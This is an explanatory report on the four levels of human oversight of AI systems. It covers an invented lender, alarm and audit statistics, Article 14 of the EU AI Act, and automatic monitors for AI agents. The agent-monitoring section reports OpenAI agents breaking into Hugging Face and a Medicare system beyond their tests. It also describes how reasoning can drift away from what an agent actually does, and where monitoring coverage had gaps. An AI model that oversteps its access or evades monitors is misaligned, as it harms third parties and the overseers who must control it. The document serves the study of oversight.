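# The four levels of human oversight of AI systems: monitoring, review, override and feedback learning

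## What human oversight is, and what the four levels are

Human oversight of an AI system means that an organisation assigns people to watch what the system does and step in when it might cause harm. An overseer is a person who has this assignment and the authority and means to carry it out. Banks, hospitals, employers and public authorities let AI systems make or prepare decisions about people, and lawmakers in Europe and elsewhere rely on human oversight to guard against those systems' mistakes. Overseers can watch the system run (monitoring), approve its decisions before they take effect (review), overrule a decision or stop the system (override), and supply corrections that change how the system decides later (feedback learning).

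In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. They found that researchers tend to invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, what evidence the reviewer sees, or whether the reviewer may overrule the machine.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition, as part of a framework that some twenty researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law developed after a 2025 seminar. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight requires at least one person who monitors the system's operation and output, and who intervenes when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it.

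Because oversight is deliberate, it needs a designated person with training and a place in the organisation. A clerk who happens to notice an odd refusal and mentions it to a colleague is not overseeing the system. The definition also says that oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe, so someone who signs off every decision and prevents nothing is an ineffective overseer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards of oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, the person must spot bad output from a system that seems to be working. In synergy, the person steps in on the errors and leaves the good output alone, ideally so well that the person and the system together outperform either one alone.

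In this framework, intervention ranges from correcting a single output to retraining or redesigning the system, so feedback learning counts as oversight. Others define oversight more narrowly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) counts adjusting a system's parameters as oversight but excludes engineering decisions, even when the same person does both. This distinction is hard to maintain, since adjusting parameters is often an engineering decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), focuses on real-time oversight because it lets a person intervene before an output takes effect.

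### An invented lender and the layers around its system

In this example, a lender's AI system decides 10,000 loan applications in an eight-hour day, about one every three seconds. It gets 2% of them wrong, or 200 a day, and the other 9,800 right. A wrong decision either grants a loan the lender should have refused or refuses one it should have granted. The lender also has an alarm, which automatically flags cases for human attention. It flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong decisions they look at and wrongly reverses 1% of the right ones. Each review takes five minutes and costs 5 euros.

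The lender and its numbers are invented. The numbers stay fixed so that readers can compare different kinds of oversight under the same conditions. Unlike real reviewers, the invented reviewer doesn't get tired or find some cases harder than others.

Gaube and colleagues divide an arrangement like this into two layers. The task layer includes the job itself (here, deciding applications), the AI system, any people who work with it, and the rules and procedures around them. The oversight layer includes the task of reducing risk, the overseers, their tools and the rules they follow. The lender's decision system and lending policy belong to the task layer, and its alarm and reviewers belong to the oversight layer. The overseers receive information from the task layer, assess the risk, decide whether to intervene, and watch the effects of any intervention.

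A person can have a role in both layers. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. The radiologist is doing the task when reading the scans, and overseeing the tool when overriding a wrong output and reporting a mistake the tool keeps making.

The oversight layer usually needs dividing further, and the framework distinguishes at least three parts:

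- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs and aims to change or halt them before they do harm. A reviewer who turns a wrongful refusal into a loan works here.
- Systemic oversight looks at the system's behaviour in the aggregate, often over days or weeks, and leads to recalibration, retraining or redesign. Its overseers look for drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in its accuracy. An analyst at the lender might find that refusals of self-employed applicants have crept up since the spring.
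- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer might order the lender's developers to retrain the system after a run of complaints.

Some problems are visible from only one of these positions. The reviewer sees one self-employed applicant at a time, so each refusal may look defensible even when the totals show a pattern. Gaube and colleagues therefore include communication between the parts, so that a reviewer who finds a problem too large to fix case by case can pass it to the developers.

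### The four levels

These layers group overseers by their position in the organisation and the span of time they look at, while the four levels describe what overseers do.

| Level | What the person sees | When the person acts | If the person does nothing | What the act changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Figures, logs and alarms from the running system | While decisions are taking effect, or afterwards | Decisions keep taking effect | Nothing by itself; it can lead to an override of one decision or of the running system |
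| Review | One proposed decision and the case behind it | Before the decision takes effect | The decision waits | That one decision |
| Override | A decision or a course of action that looks wrong | Before or after a decision takes effect, or while the system runs | The decision stays as the system made it, or the system carries on | One decision, or the running system |
| Feedback learning | Past decisions, with any outcomes known so far | After the decisions and before the system next changes | The system goes on deciding as before | Future decisions |

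Monitoring and review differ most in the column on what happens when the overseer does nothing. If the lender's only overseer falls asleep, 10,000 decisions still go out that day under monitoring, but none go out under review, because each one needs the overseer's approval.

The four levels are different functions and are not ranked. Feedback learning is no stricter than monitoring, and a lender does not progress from one level to the next. A single loan refusal can involve all four within an hour. A monitoring alarm flags the refusal, the lender holds the letter until a reviewer has looked at the case, the reviewer reverses the refusal, and the lender stores the reversal as an example for the next round of training.

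No standard sets out these four levels. European standards bodies are drafting one that covers human oversight, prEN 18229-1, but AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, described it as still under development in December 2025. Other schemes divide oversight differently. In *Beyond 'human in the loop'*, the consultant Tey Bannerman sorts sixteen approaches by what an organisation wants most (speed, accuracy, compliance or innovation) and how much is at stake. The sixteen include monitored automation, expert review, expert override and feedback learning, as well as spot checks and mandatory approval. Mandatory approval would count as review in the table above.

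Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, calls oversight first-degree if the overseer could have changed the initial decision, and second-degree if they can only correct it afterwards. Override can be first-degree, as when a reviewer reverses a refusal before the letter goes out, or second-degree, as when an auditor reverses it a month later. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define oversight more narrowly. They reserve "control" for operational measures before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" for governance and for what happens after the fact, so whether mandatory approval counts as oversight is disputed. They draw this distinction because oversight in their sense mostly detects and repairs failures, and prevents them only where somebody also has control.

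### Where the vocabulary comes from

The idea of a person supervising an automatic system is older than today's AI. Engineers call it supervisory control. A computer runs a machine or process, while a person occasionally gives it instructions, reads its reports and steps in when necessary. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined this arrangement in remotely operated undersea vehicles. It is the usual source for the levels of automation, a ten-step scale that runs from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it and deciding whether to tell the person. Around the middle of the scale, the computer acts only if the person approves. One step up, it acts unless the person stops it in time. Review and monitoring differ in much the same way.

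The 1978 scale ranks its levels by how much the machine does alone. Drawing on later criticism of such scales, Manheim and Homewood argue that the scales assume a single loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with the person either inside or outside it. Many failures arise during orienting, when the person has lost track of the situation, and the scales do little to address that. Psychologists and engineers had noticed the human side of the problem early. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that gave operators a great deal of responsibility and very little to do.

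European policy adopted different terms in 2019, when the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published ethics guidelines that named three approaches. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which AESIA's guide calls impossible or undesirable in many cases. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. With a human in command, a person oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether, when and how to use it.

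The first two phrases have since acquired narrower meanings. A human is in the loop when every decision needs a human contribution before it goes out, and on the loop when decisions go out by default but a human can intervene. Review therefore puts a person in the loop, while monitoring combined with a power to override puts a person on the loop. Being in command does not exactly match any of the four levels, because it includes the choice never to switch the system on. Feedback learning has no counterpart among the three approaches.

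### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turned such guidance into law for high-risk systems, those whose use could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market) must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

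- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm.

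Article 14 lists monitoring and override but not feedback learning. It requires prior review only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exemption for policing, migration, border control and asylum where Union or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Article 14 therefore does not oblige a lender to have a person approve each loan, although European data protection law has separate rules on fully automated decisions.

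The European Union has postponed these duties through an amending regulation, the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product legislation in Annex I. The National Law Review counts credit assessment among the Annex III uses, so the lender's duties would start on the earlier date. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the original start date, 2 August 2026.

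A system already on the market on the date the rules take effect for it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore install a system in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and stay outside Article 14. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

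Laux objected that the Commission's draft demanded effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. The adopted list of abilities is close to the draft's, so the objection still applies.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues propose an answer to the question that Article 14 leaves open. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They identify four conditions, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met.

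Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the organisation ignores by default. The amount of power needed depends on the case. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the fault.

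Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary. At the lender, a new decision appears every three seconds, so a person who watches all of them knows almost nothing about any one applicant. Someone who spends five minutes on a file gains that knowledge, but only about that applicant.

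An overseer has self-control if they can choose any course of action open to them and follow it through. Sleep deprivation, drugs or the job itself can take this away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. The National Research Council described this kind of job four decades earlier.

An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce risk while giving due weight to the interests of everyone affected. A racist overseer who marks down applicants of colour whom the system ranked highly clearly lacks such intentions. Conflicts of role are a more common problem. For example, a personnel manager may have to guard against unfair rejections and also invite only the candidates who look best on paper. A loan reviewer whose bonus rises with the number of loans granted would face a similar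 conflict.

According to Sterz and colleagues, meeting the first three conditions also makes a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. They warn against reading this as a theory of legal liability. Morally, though, an organisation that gives an overseer neither power nor knowledge cannot fairly blame that person when things go wrong. Gaube and colleagues similarly complain that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

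There is some evidence that overseers notice when they lack a meaningful choice. In the drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show whether a real choice would have made participants better at preventing crashes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of overseers' jobs. It recommends stimulating and meaningful work with autonomy, but acknowledges that designers may be unable to keep out someone with bad intentions.

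The four conditions describe the overseer's situation, while Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the harm it prevents, so the two tests can give different results. The lender's reviewer may have full authority, the whole file, a clear head and good intentions, and still miss 40% of the wrong decisions. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective if they are effective enough for the context. They don't specify how much is enough, and Article 14 sets no figure either.

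## Monitoring: watching a system while it runs

Under monitoring, the lender's refusal letter goes out before any overseer looks at the case, so monitoring limits harm only if somebody notices the problem soon enough to act on it. Gaube and colleagues define monitoring as observing behaviour and outputs against benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms. Without a benchmark for how many refusals to expect, an overseer learns little from seeing 4,000 of them.

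### From the log to the overseer

Monitoring starts with a log. For each application, the lender's system should record the data it received, its decision, the time, the model version and the model's confidence. The lender later adds what happened to the loan. Missing data limits all later checks. For example, if the lender doesn't record which applicants are self-employed, nobody can find out whether the system treats them worse.

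Software then computes measures from the log. Gaube and colleagues list several that can indicate a problem, including outputs that depart from their expected distribution, violations of the rules of the field, low confidence, and signs that the system faces cases unlike those it was trained on. An alarm based on one of these measures has to reach a particular person. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

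That person also needs to know whether they may reverse the decision, pass the case to someone else, ask the developers for help or halt the system. An organisation that has not decided this before the first serious alarm loses time looking for someone with the authority to act.

Overseers can watch every output or only a sample, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. They can also watch single decisions or totals, which changes the steps involved.

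| Step | Single decisions | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| What the log must hold | The application, the decision and the model's confidence | The same records for all applicants, plus audit results and loan outcomes |
| What the software computes | How doubtful this decision looks | Error rates, differences between groups, changes in the applicants' data |
| What raises an alarm | A score above a threshold | A lasting departure from the usual level |
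| Who sees the alarm | A loan officer, within minutes | An analyst, after days or weeks |
| What that person may do | Reverse the decision or pass on the case | Ask for retraining, a new policy or a halt |

Neither kind of monitoring can replace the other. Totals can reveal a pattern that no single refusal does, but they hide a ruinous mistake, because one wrong decision among 10,000 raises the error rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

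### Three things that have to go right

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly.

Information is available if the overseer can get it in time. Delay is a serious problem in lending, where a bad loan may take a year to go wrong. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender has no outcome to show whether the refusal was a mistake. Information can also be scattered across several systems, so that nobody sees enough of it to recognise a fault.

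Detection depends on the overseer and on how the screen presents information. A tired person will probably miss a warning shown in small type for a few seconds among forty others. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear interfaces, alarms that rank cases by priority, and training on which cues matter.

Interpretation means judging how likely and how serious the problem is. Prior beliefs, experience and the expected consequences of being wrong all affect that judgement. An analyst whose manager complained about the last unnecessary halt will want more evidence before proposing another. Clear standards for what counts as a problem help, as does telling overseers how their past judgements turned out.

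In a 2026 case, monitoring failed at this last stage because people noticed unusual activity but underestimated what it meant. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an alarm on 27 June from a security tool in the company's research environment. Responders traced the activity to a test of the hacking skills of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out many steps with software tools on their own. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after another alarm, responders found that the agents had compromised an internal service, and took the service offline that day. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

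### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory describes how well someone or something can distinguish a signal from similar noise. Engineers developed it for radar, and Green and Swets set out its use in psychology in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966).

At the lender, the signal is a wrong decision. Flagging a wrong decision is a hit, failing to flag one is a miss, and flagging a right decision is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions that the alarm flags (90% here), and the false-alarm rate is the share of right decisions that it flags (5%).

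Suppose the alarm gives every decision a score for how suspicious it looks. Wrong decisions score higher on average, but the two sets of scores overlap. The alarm flags everything above a threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the two sets of scores lie. If both sets follow bell curves of equal width, the usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For the lender, d′ = 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ as it was. To raise d′, the lender needs better information or a better way of using it.

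The alarm flags 180 of the day's 200 wrong decisions and 490 of the 9,800 right ones. That makes 670 alarms a day, one every 43 seconds, and only 27% of them are true. Most are false, even though the alarm flags just 5% of right decisions, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Checking all 670 at five minutes each takes almost 56 hours, a full day's work for seven people.

The lender could move the threshold. The table shows what would happen to the same 10,000 decisions if d′ stayed the same.

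| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 145 | 55 | 98 | 243 | 60% |
| The lender's own | 180 | 20 | 490 | 670 | 27% |
| Lower | 198 | 2 | 2,688 | 2,886 | 7% |

Switching from the lender's threshold to the lower one catches 18 more wrong decisions and adds 2,216 alarms. At 5 euros per alarm checked, each extra catch costs about 616 euros. That may be cheap for a large business loan that the lender should have refused, and far too much for a small overdraft. The theory describes the trade-off between catching more wrong decisions and checking more alarms, but the lender must decide how much catching a wrong decision is worth.

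The share of true alarms also depends on the decision system's error rate. If that rate fell from 2% to 0.5% and the alarm's two rates stayed the same, the alarm would produce about 45 hits and 498 false alarms a day, so only 8% of alarms would be true. Overseers thus have more reason to dismiss any particular alarm when the decision system is better.

At the lender's own threshold, the alarm misses 20 wrong decisions a day. Those decisions look exactly like the thousands of right ones that it also didn't flag. The lender can find them through complaints or by checking a random sample of all decisions, flagged or not.

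### Finding drift in the totals

Suppose auditors at the lender re-examine 500 randomly chosen decisions every day and correctly identify the wrong ones. At an error rate of 2%, they find 10 on an average day. Chance typically moves the count by about three in either direction, so a single day with 13 errors is weak evidence that the error rate has risen. Two weeks of such days would be much stronger evidence, so the lender needs a rule that adds up the evidence across days.

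The cumulative sum is one such rule. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) for checking the quality of factory output. Each day the lender computes

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k).

Here x_t is the number of errors in today's audit, m is the usual number, and k is an allowance for chance. S_(t−1) is yesterday's sum. The maximum keeps the sum from falling below zero, so a long run of good days can't hide a later decline.

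Let m be 10 and k be 5, and let the alarm sound when the sum goes above 20. On a normal day the lender adds 10 − 10 − 5 = −5, so the sum stays at zero. If the error rate doubles, the auditors find 20 errors a day and each day adds 5. The sum runs 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, and the alarm sounds on day five. By then the system has made about 2,000 wrong decisions instead of the usual 1,000.

An alarm set at 8 would sound on day two, but random bad days would set it off more often. With an allowance of 5, if errors rise only to 14 a day, the sum does not grow on average, because 14 − 10 − 5 is negative. The lender could then have 40% more errors for a long time before the alarm sounded. A smaller allowance would detect this increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

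The auditors' accuracy matters even more. If they were only as good as the lender's reviewers, they would recognise 60% of the wrong decisions and mistake 1% of the right ones for errors. They would report about 11 errors on a normal day and about 17 after the error rate doubled. The sum would grow by less than 2 a day, and the alarm would sound on day twelve.

Differences between groups take longer to find. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, a random audit of 500 applicants includes about 50 who are self-employed and finds one error among them on a normal day. An increase to two a day is hard to tell from chance. The lender could audit more self-employed applicants, or compare refusal rates between groups, which uses every decision and requires no audit. But a higher refusal rate can reflect real differences in income, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't establish that the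 system is unfair.

The lender can also compare this month's applicants with those in the training data. It can do this before anyone knows which decisions were right, so the comparison can give an early warning. But it may also mislead, because applicants may change without making the system less accurate, and the link between income and repayment may change while the applicants look the same.

### How well people keep watch

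Alarms and audits still depend on people's attention, which psychologists have studied since the early days of radar. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps, and to respond when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later half-hours. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

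People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

A third problem is complacency, which means checking a machine less than the risk warrants because it usually works. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simulated flight task. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system handled engine faults, and they were supposed to catch the faults it missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four in five when it switched between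 high and low every ten minutes. In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the engine, and they did well whether or not the reliability varied. So the problem came from combining other work with monitoring a machine that behaved predictably, which many overseers do.

These experiments used dials, luggage and simulated aircraft, so their percentages don't carry over to loan files, but they suggest why the lender's alarm both helps and hinders its overseers. One in fifty decisions overall is wrong, a rate close to the lowest in the luggage experiment, while more than one in four flagged decisions is wrong. But someone who has learned to rely on the alarm has little reason to check unflagged decisions, which include 20 wrong ones a day.

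In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), specialists in computer science and psychology oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and check there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The study reports how participants experienced the task and doesn't measure how many errors they missed. Still, their preferred strategies make sense when time is short, provided that someone also checks a sample of the cases nobody suspects.

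Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse over time because overseeing AI agents erodes the skills that oversight needs. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moment when it fails. They also cite research in which experienced software developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns general uses of AI, such as essay writing. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them regular practice in the underlying work.

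An overseer with other duties should spend less time checking a system that is right 98% of the time than one that is right 80% of the time. But the overseer needs an up-to-date error rate to know how much checking is enough, and only a regular audit can supply it.

### Automatic monitors for AI agents

Agents give an overseer far more to review than the lender's system does. Mitchell and colleagues describe a stream of plans, tool calls and intermediate results that appears faster than users can meaningfully review it. Developers have therefore put a second AI system between the agent and the overseer to read everything and pass a small part to people.

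OpenAI uses such a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor normally receives the whole record of a session: the messages from users and developers, the agent's stated reasoning, each tool call and what the tool returned. People see only the interactions that look problematic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor grades cases by severity and that members of OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed the moderately severe ones. The monitor mostly checks actions after the agent has taken them. A faster one could eventually check them beforehand, which would make part of monitoring more like review.

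A model's stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. It can show what an action is for. An agent that deletes a file may be tidying up or destroying evidence, and the command looks the same in both cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

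Monitoring an agent's reasoning works only while that reasoning reflects what the agent is doing reasonably well. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove an agent's actions. Training can also make the reasoning less reliable, for instance if developers use a monitor's verdict as a reward and the model learns to write reasoning that gets a good verdict. OpenAI found that some of its training had accidentally taken models' reasoning into account, and published evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed that evidence and mostly agreed.

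Even with good access to a model's reasoning, a monitor that judges one step at a time can miss where the steps lead. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of trajectories (whole sequences of actions). In OpenAI's words, the monitor then has to consider "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

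SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the coding monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, as well as some they had not reported.

In terms of signal detection theory, the 1,000 alarms include hits and false alarms but not the cases the monitor missed. The comparison with employees' reports gives a hit rate of 100%, but only for misbehaviour that a person had already noticed. The monitor and the employees could both miss subtle misbehaviour. A better test would be to add known examples of misbehaviour to the stream, including some designed to be hard to spot, and count how many the monitor catches.

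A developer can monitor nearly all of one activity and still have a large gap elsewhere. Less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic fell outside the coding monitor's reach, according to IT Brief UK. But OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning had focused on coding and less on research workloads, according to its incident report, and the July attack on Hugging Face came from a research workload.

OpenAI has since been trying to close the gap. It wants its monitors to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools, and it paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, partly to extend coverage. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new system adds about a fifth to the computing power needed for the work it covers. The system also includes classifiers that read a model's internal activity as well as its text, according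 to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

The change in how staff must respond to an alarm may matter as much. OpenAI's incident report sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alarms page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the responders had to find a reason to stop the test. The new rule lowers the threshold for stopping, so OpenAI should expect more needless pauses and fewer late ones. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

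Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### Two slow detections in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. An alarm about other activity led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

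The second case took longer. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) covered Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement that an OpenAI agent had broken into a system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Albanese said that, as far as the government knew at that stage, the agent had not accessed personal information. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent gained access on 18 June, OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and it notified the responsible Australian agency after another 30 days, on 10 September.

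The two delays arose in different parts of the process. OpenAI told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*) that it found the Medicare access while reviewing past activity for misbehaviour. The records existed, but nobody recognised what was in them for almost eight weeks. OpenAI said it spent the next month validating and investigating the facts. It then emailed a general government mailbox that staff check once a day, and Engadget reports that the news reached the responsible minister a week later, on 17 September. OpenAI's review still has months to run, so it may find even older cases.

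OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate knowing what had happened and where to look. Even if the estimate is right, the warning would have helped only if the person who answered the page had judged the alarm correctly and stopped the test.

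## Review: approving decisions before they take effect

Under review, the lender sends its letter only after a person has approved the decision, so a slow reviewer keeps applicants waiting. Review works only if the lender has enough reviewers to keep up with the system and those reviewers can recognise wrong decisions.

### From the queue to the letter

When the system has made a decision on an application, software marks the decision as pending and places it in a queue. A reviewer opens the case and sees the application, the supporting documents, the proposed decision and perhaps a confidence score. The reviewer can approve the proposal, change it, reject it or pass the case to a senior colleague. The software records the choice with the reviewer's name, the time and the reason, and then releases the decision letter.

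Small choices in the software can undo this. If the queue released any case that nobody had opened within 24 hours, hundreds of decisions would take effect without review in a busy week. The lender would then have monitoring with a right to object, even if it called the process review. An approval should also lapse when the case changes. If a corrected payslip arrives after the reviewer has approved a loan, someone needs to review the application again.

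The form that reviewers fill in can also discourage disagreement. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that disagreeing with a system may take more justification than agreeing with it. If a lender requires a written reason for each reversal but only one click for each approval, approving is easier. The lender could instead ask for a short reason in both cases. The EDPS points out that reviewers may also hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

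### Every decision, or only some

The lender could review all 10,000 decisions, only the 670 that its alarm flags, or a random 670.

| | All 10,000 | The 670 flagged | A random 670 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time | 833 hours | 56 hours | 56 hours |
| Cost | 50,000 euros | 3,350 euros | 3,350 euros |
| Wrong decisions among them | 200 | 180 | 13 |
| Wrong decisions caught | 120 | 108 | 8 |
| Cost per catch | 417 euros | 31 euros | 417 euros |

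Full review would keep more than a hundred people busy all day and catch only 12 more wrong decisions than selective review. Catching those 12 would cost 46,650 euros, or about 3,900 euros each. Full review would also reverse 98 correct decisions, compared with about 5 under selective review.

Whether a review is worth its price depends on the chance that the decision is wrong (p) and the loss if it is (L). A reviewer catches 60% of wrong decisions and each review costs 5 euros, so a review pays when

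0.6 × p × L > 5 euros.

This leaves out the harm from wrongly reversed decisions. Among flagged cases, p is 180/670, or 27%, and a review pays for itself if a mistake would cost more than 31 euros. Among unflagged cases, p is 20/9,330, or about 0.2%, and a mistake would have to cost more than about 3,900 euros. So the lender has good reason to review every flagged case and every large unflagged loan.

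Software can estimate p in several ways. In one example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, a language model is given the same medical question ten times. If the answers fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning, the disagreement suggests that the answer is uncertain and a person should check it. This method misses errors that the model repeats, because ten identical wrong answers show no disagreement. When a trusted reference text is available, software can instead check how much of the answer the text supports. In their example, the text supports three of the four claims, a score of 0.75. This is below the deployer's threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a reviewer.

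The lender would catch more wrong decisions by improving its reviewers than by improving its alarm. Under selective review, 92 wrong decisions a day go out. The alarm misses 20 of them, and reviewers look at the other 72 and approve them. An alarm that flagged all 200 wrong decisions would raise the number caught from 108 to 120, while reviewers who caught 80% of the wrong decisions they saw would raise it to 144 with the current alarm.

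The lender could also send the 557 flagged cases that the first reviewer left unchanged to a second reviewer. That would take another 46 hours and catch about 43 more wrong decisions, at roughly 65 euros each. This is far cheaper than reviewing unflagged cases, but the calculation assumes that the second reviewer is just as likely to catch what the first one missed, when in practice reviewers tend to find the same cases hard.

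### A trial of risk-based review

Swedish researchers have tested something similar in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The system also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

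The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided to call the new procedure non-inferior if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result just met that standard, but it does not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers.

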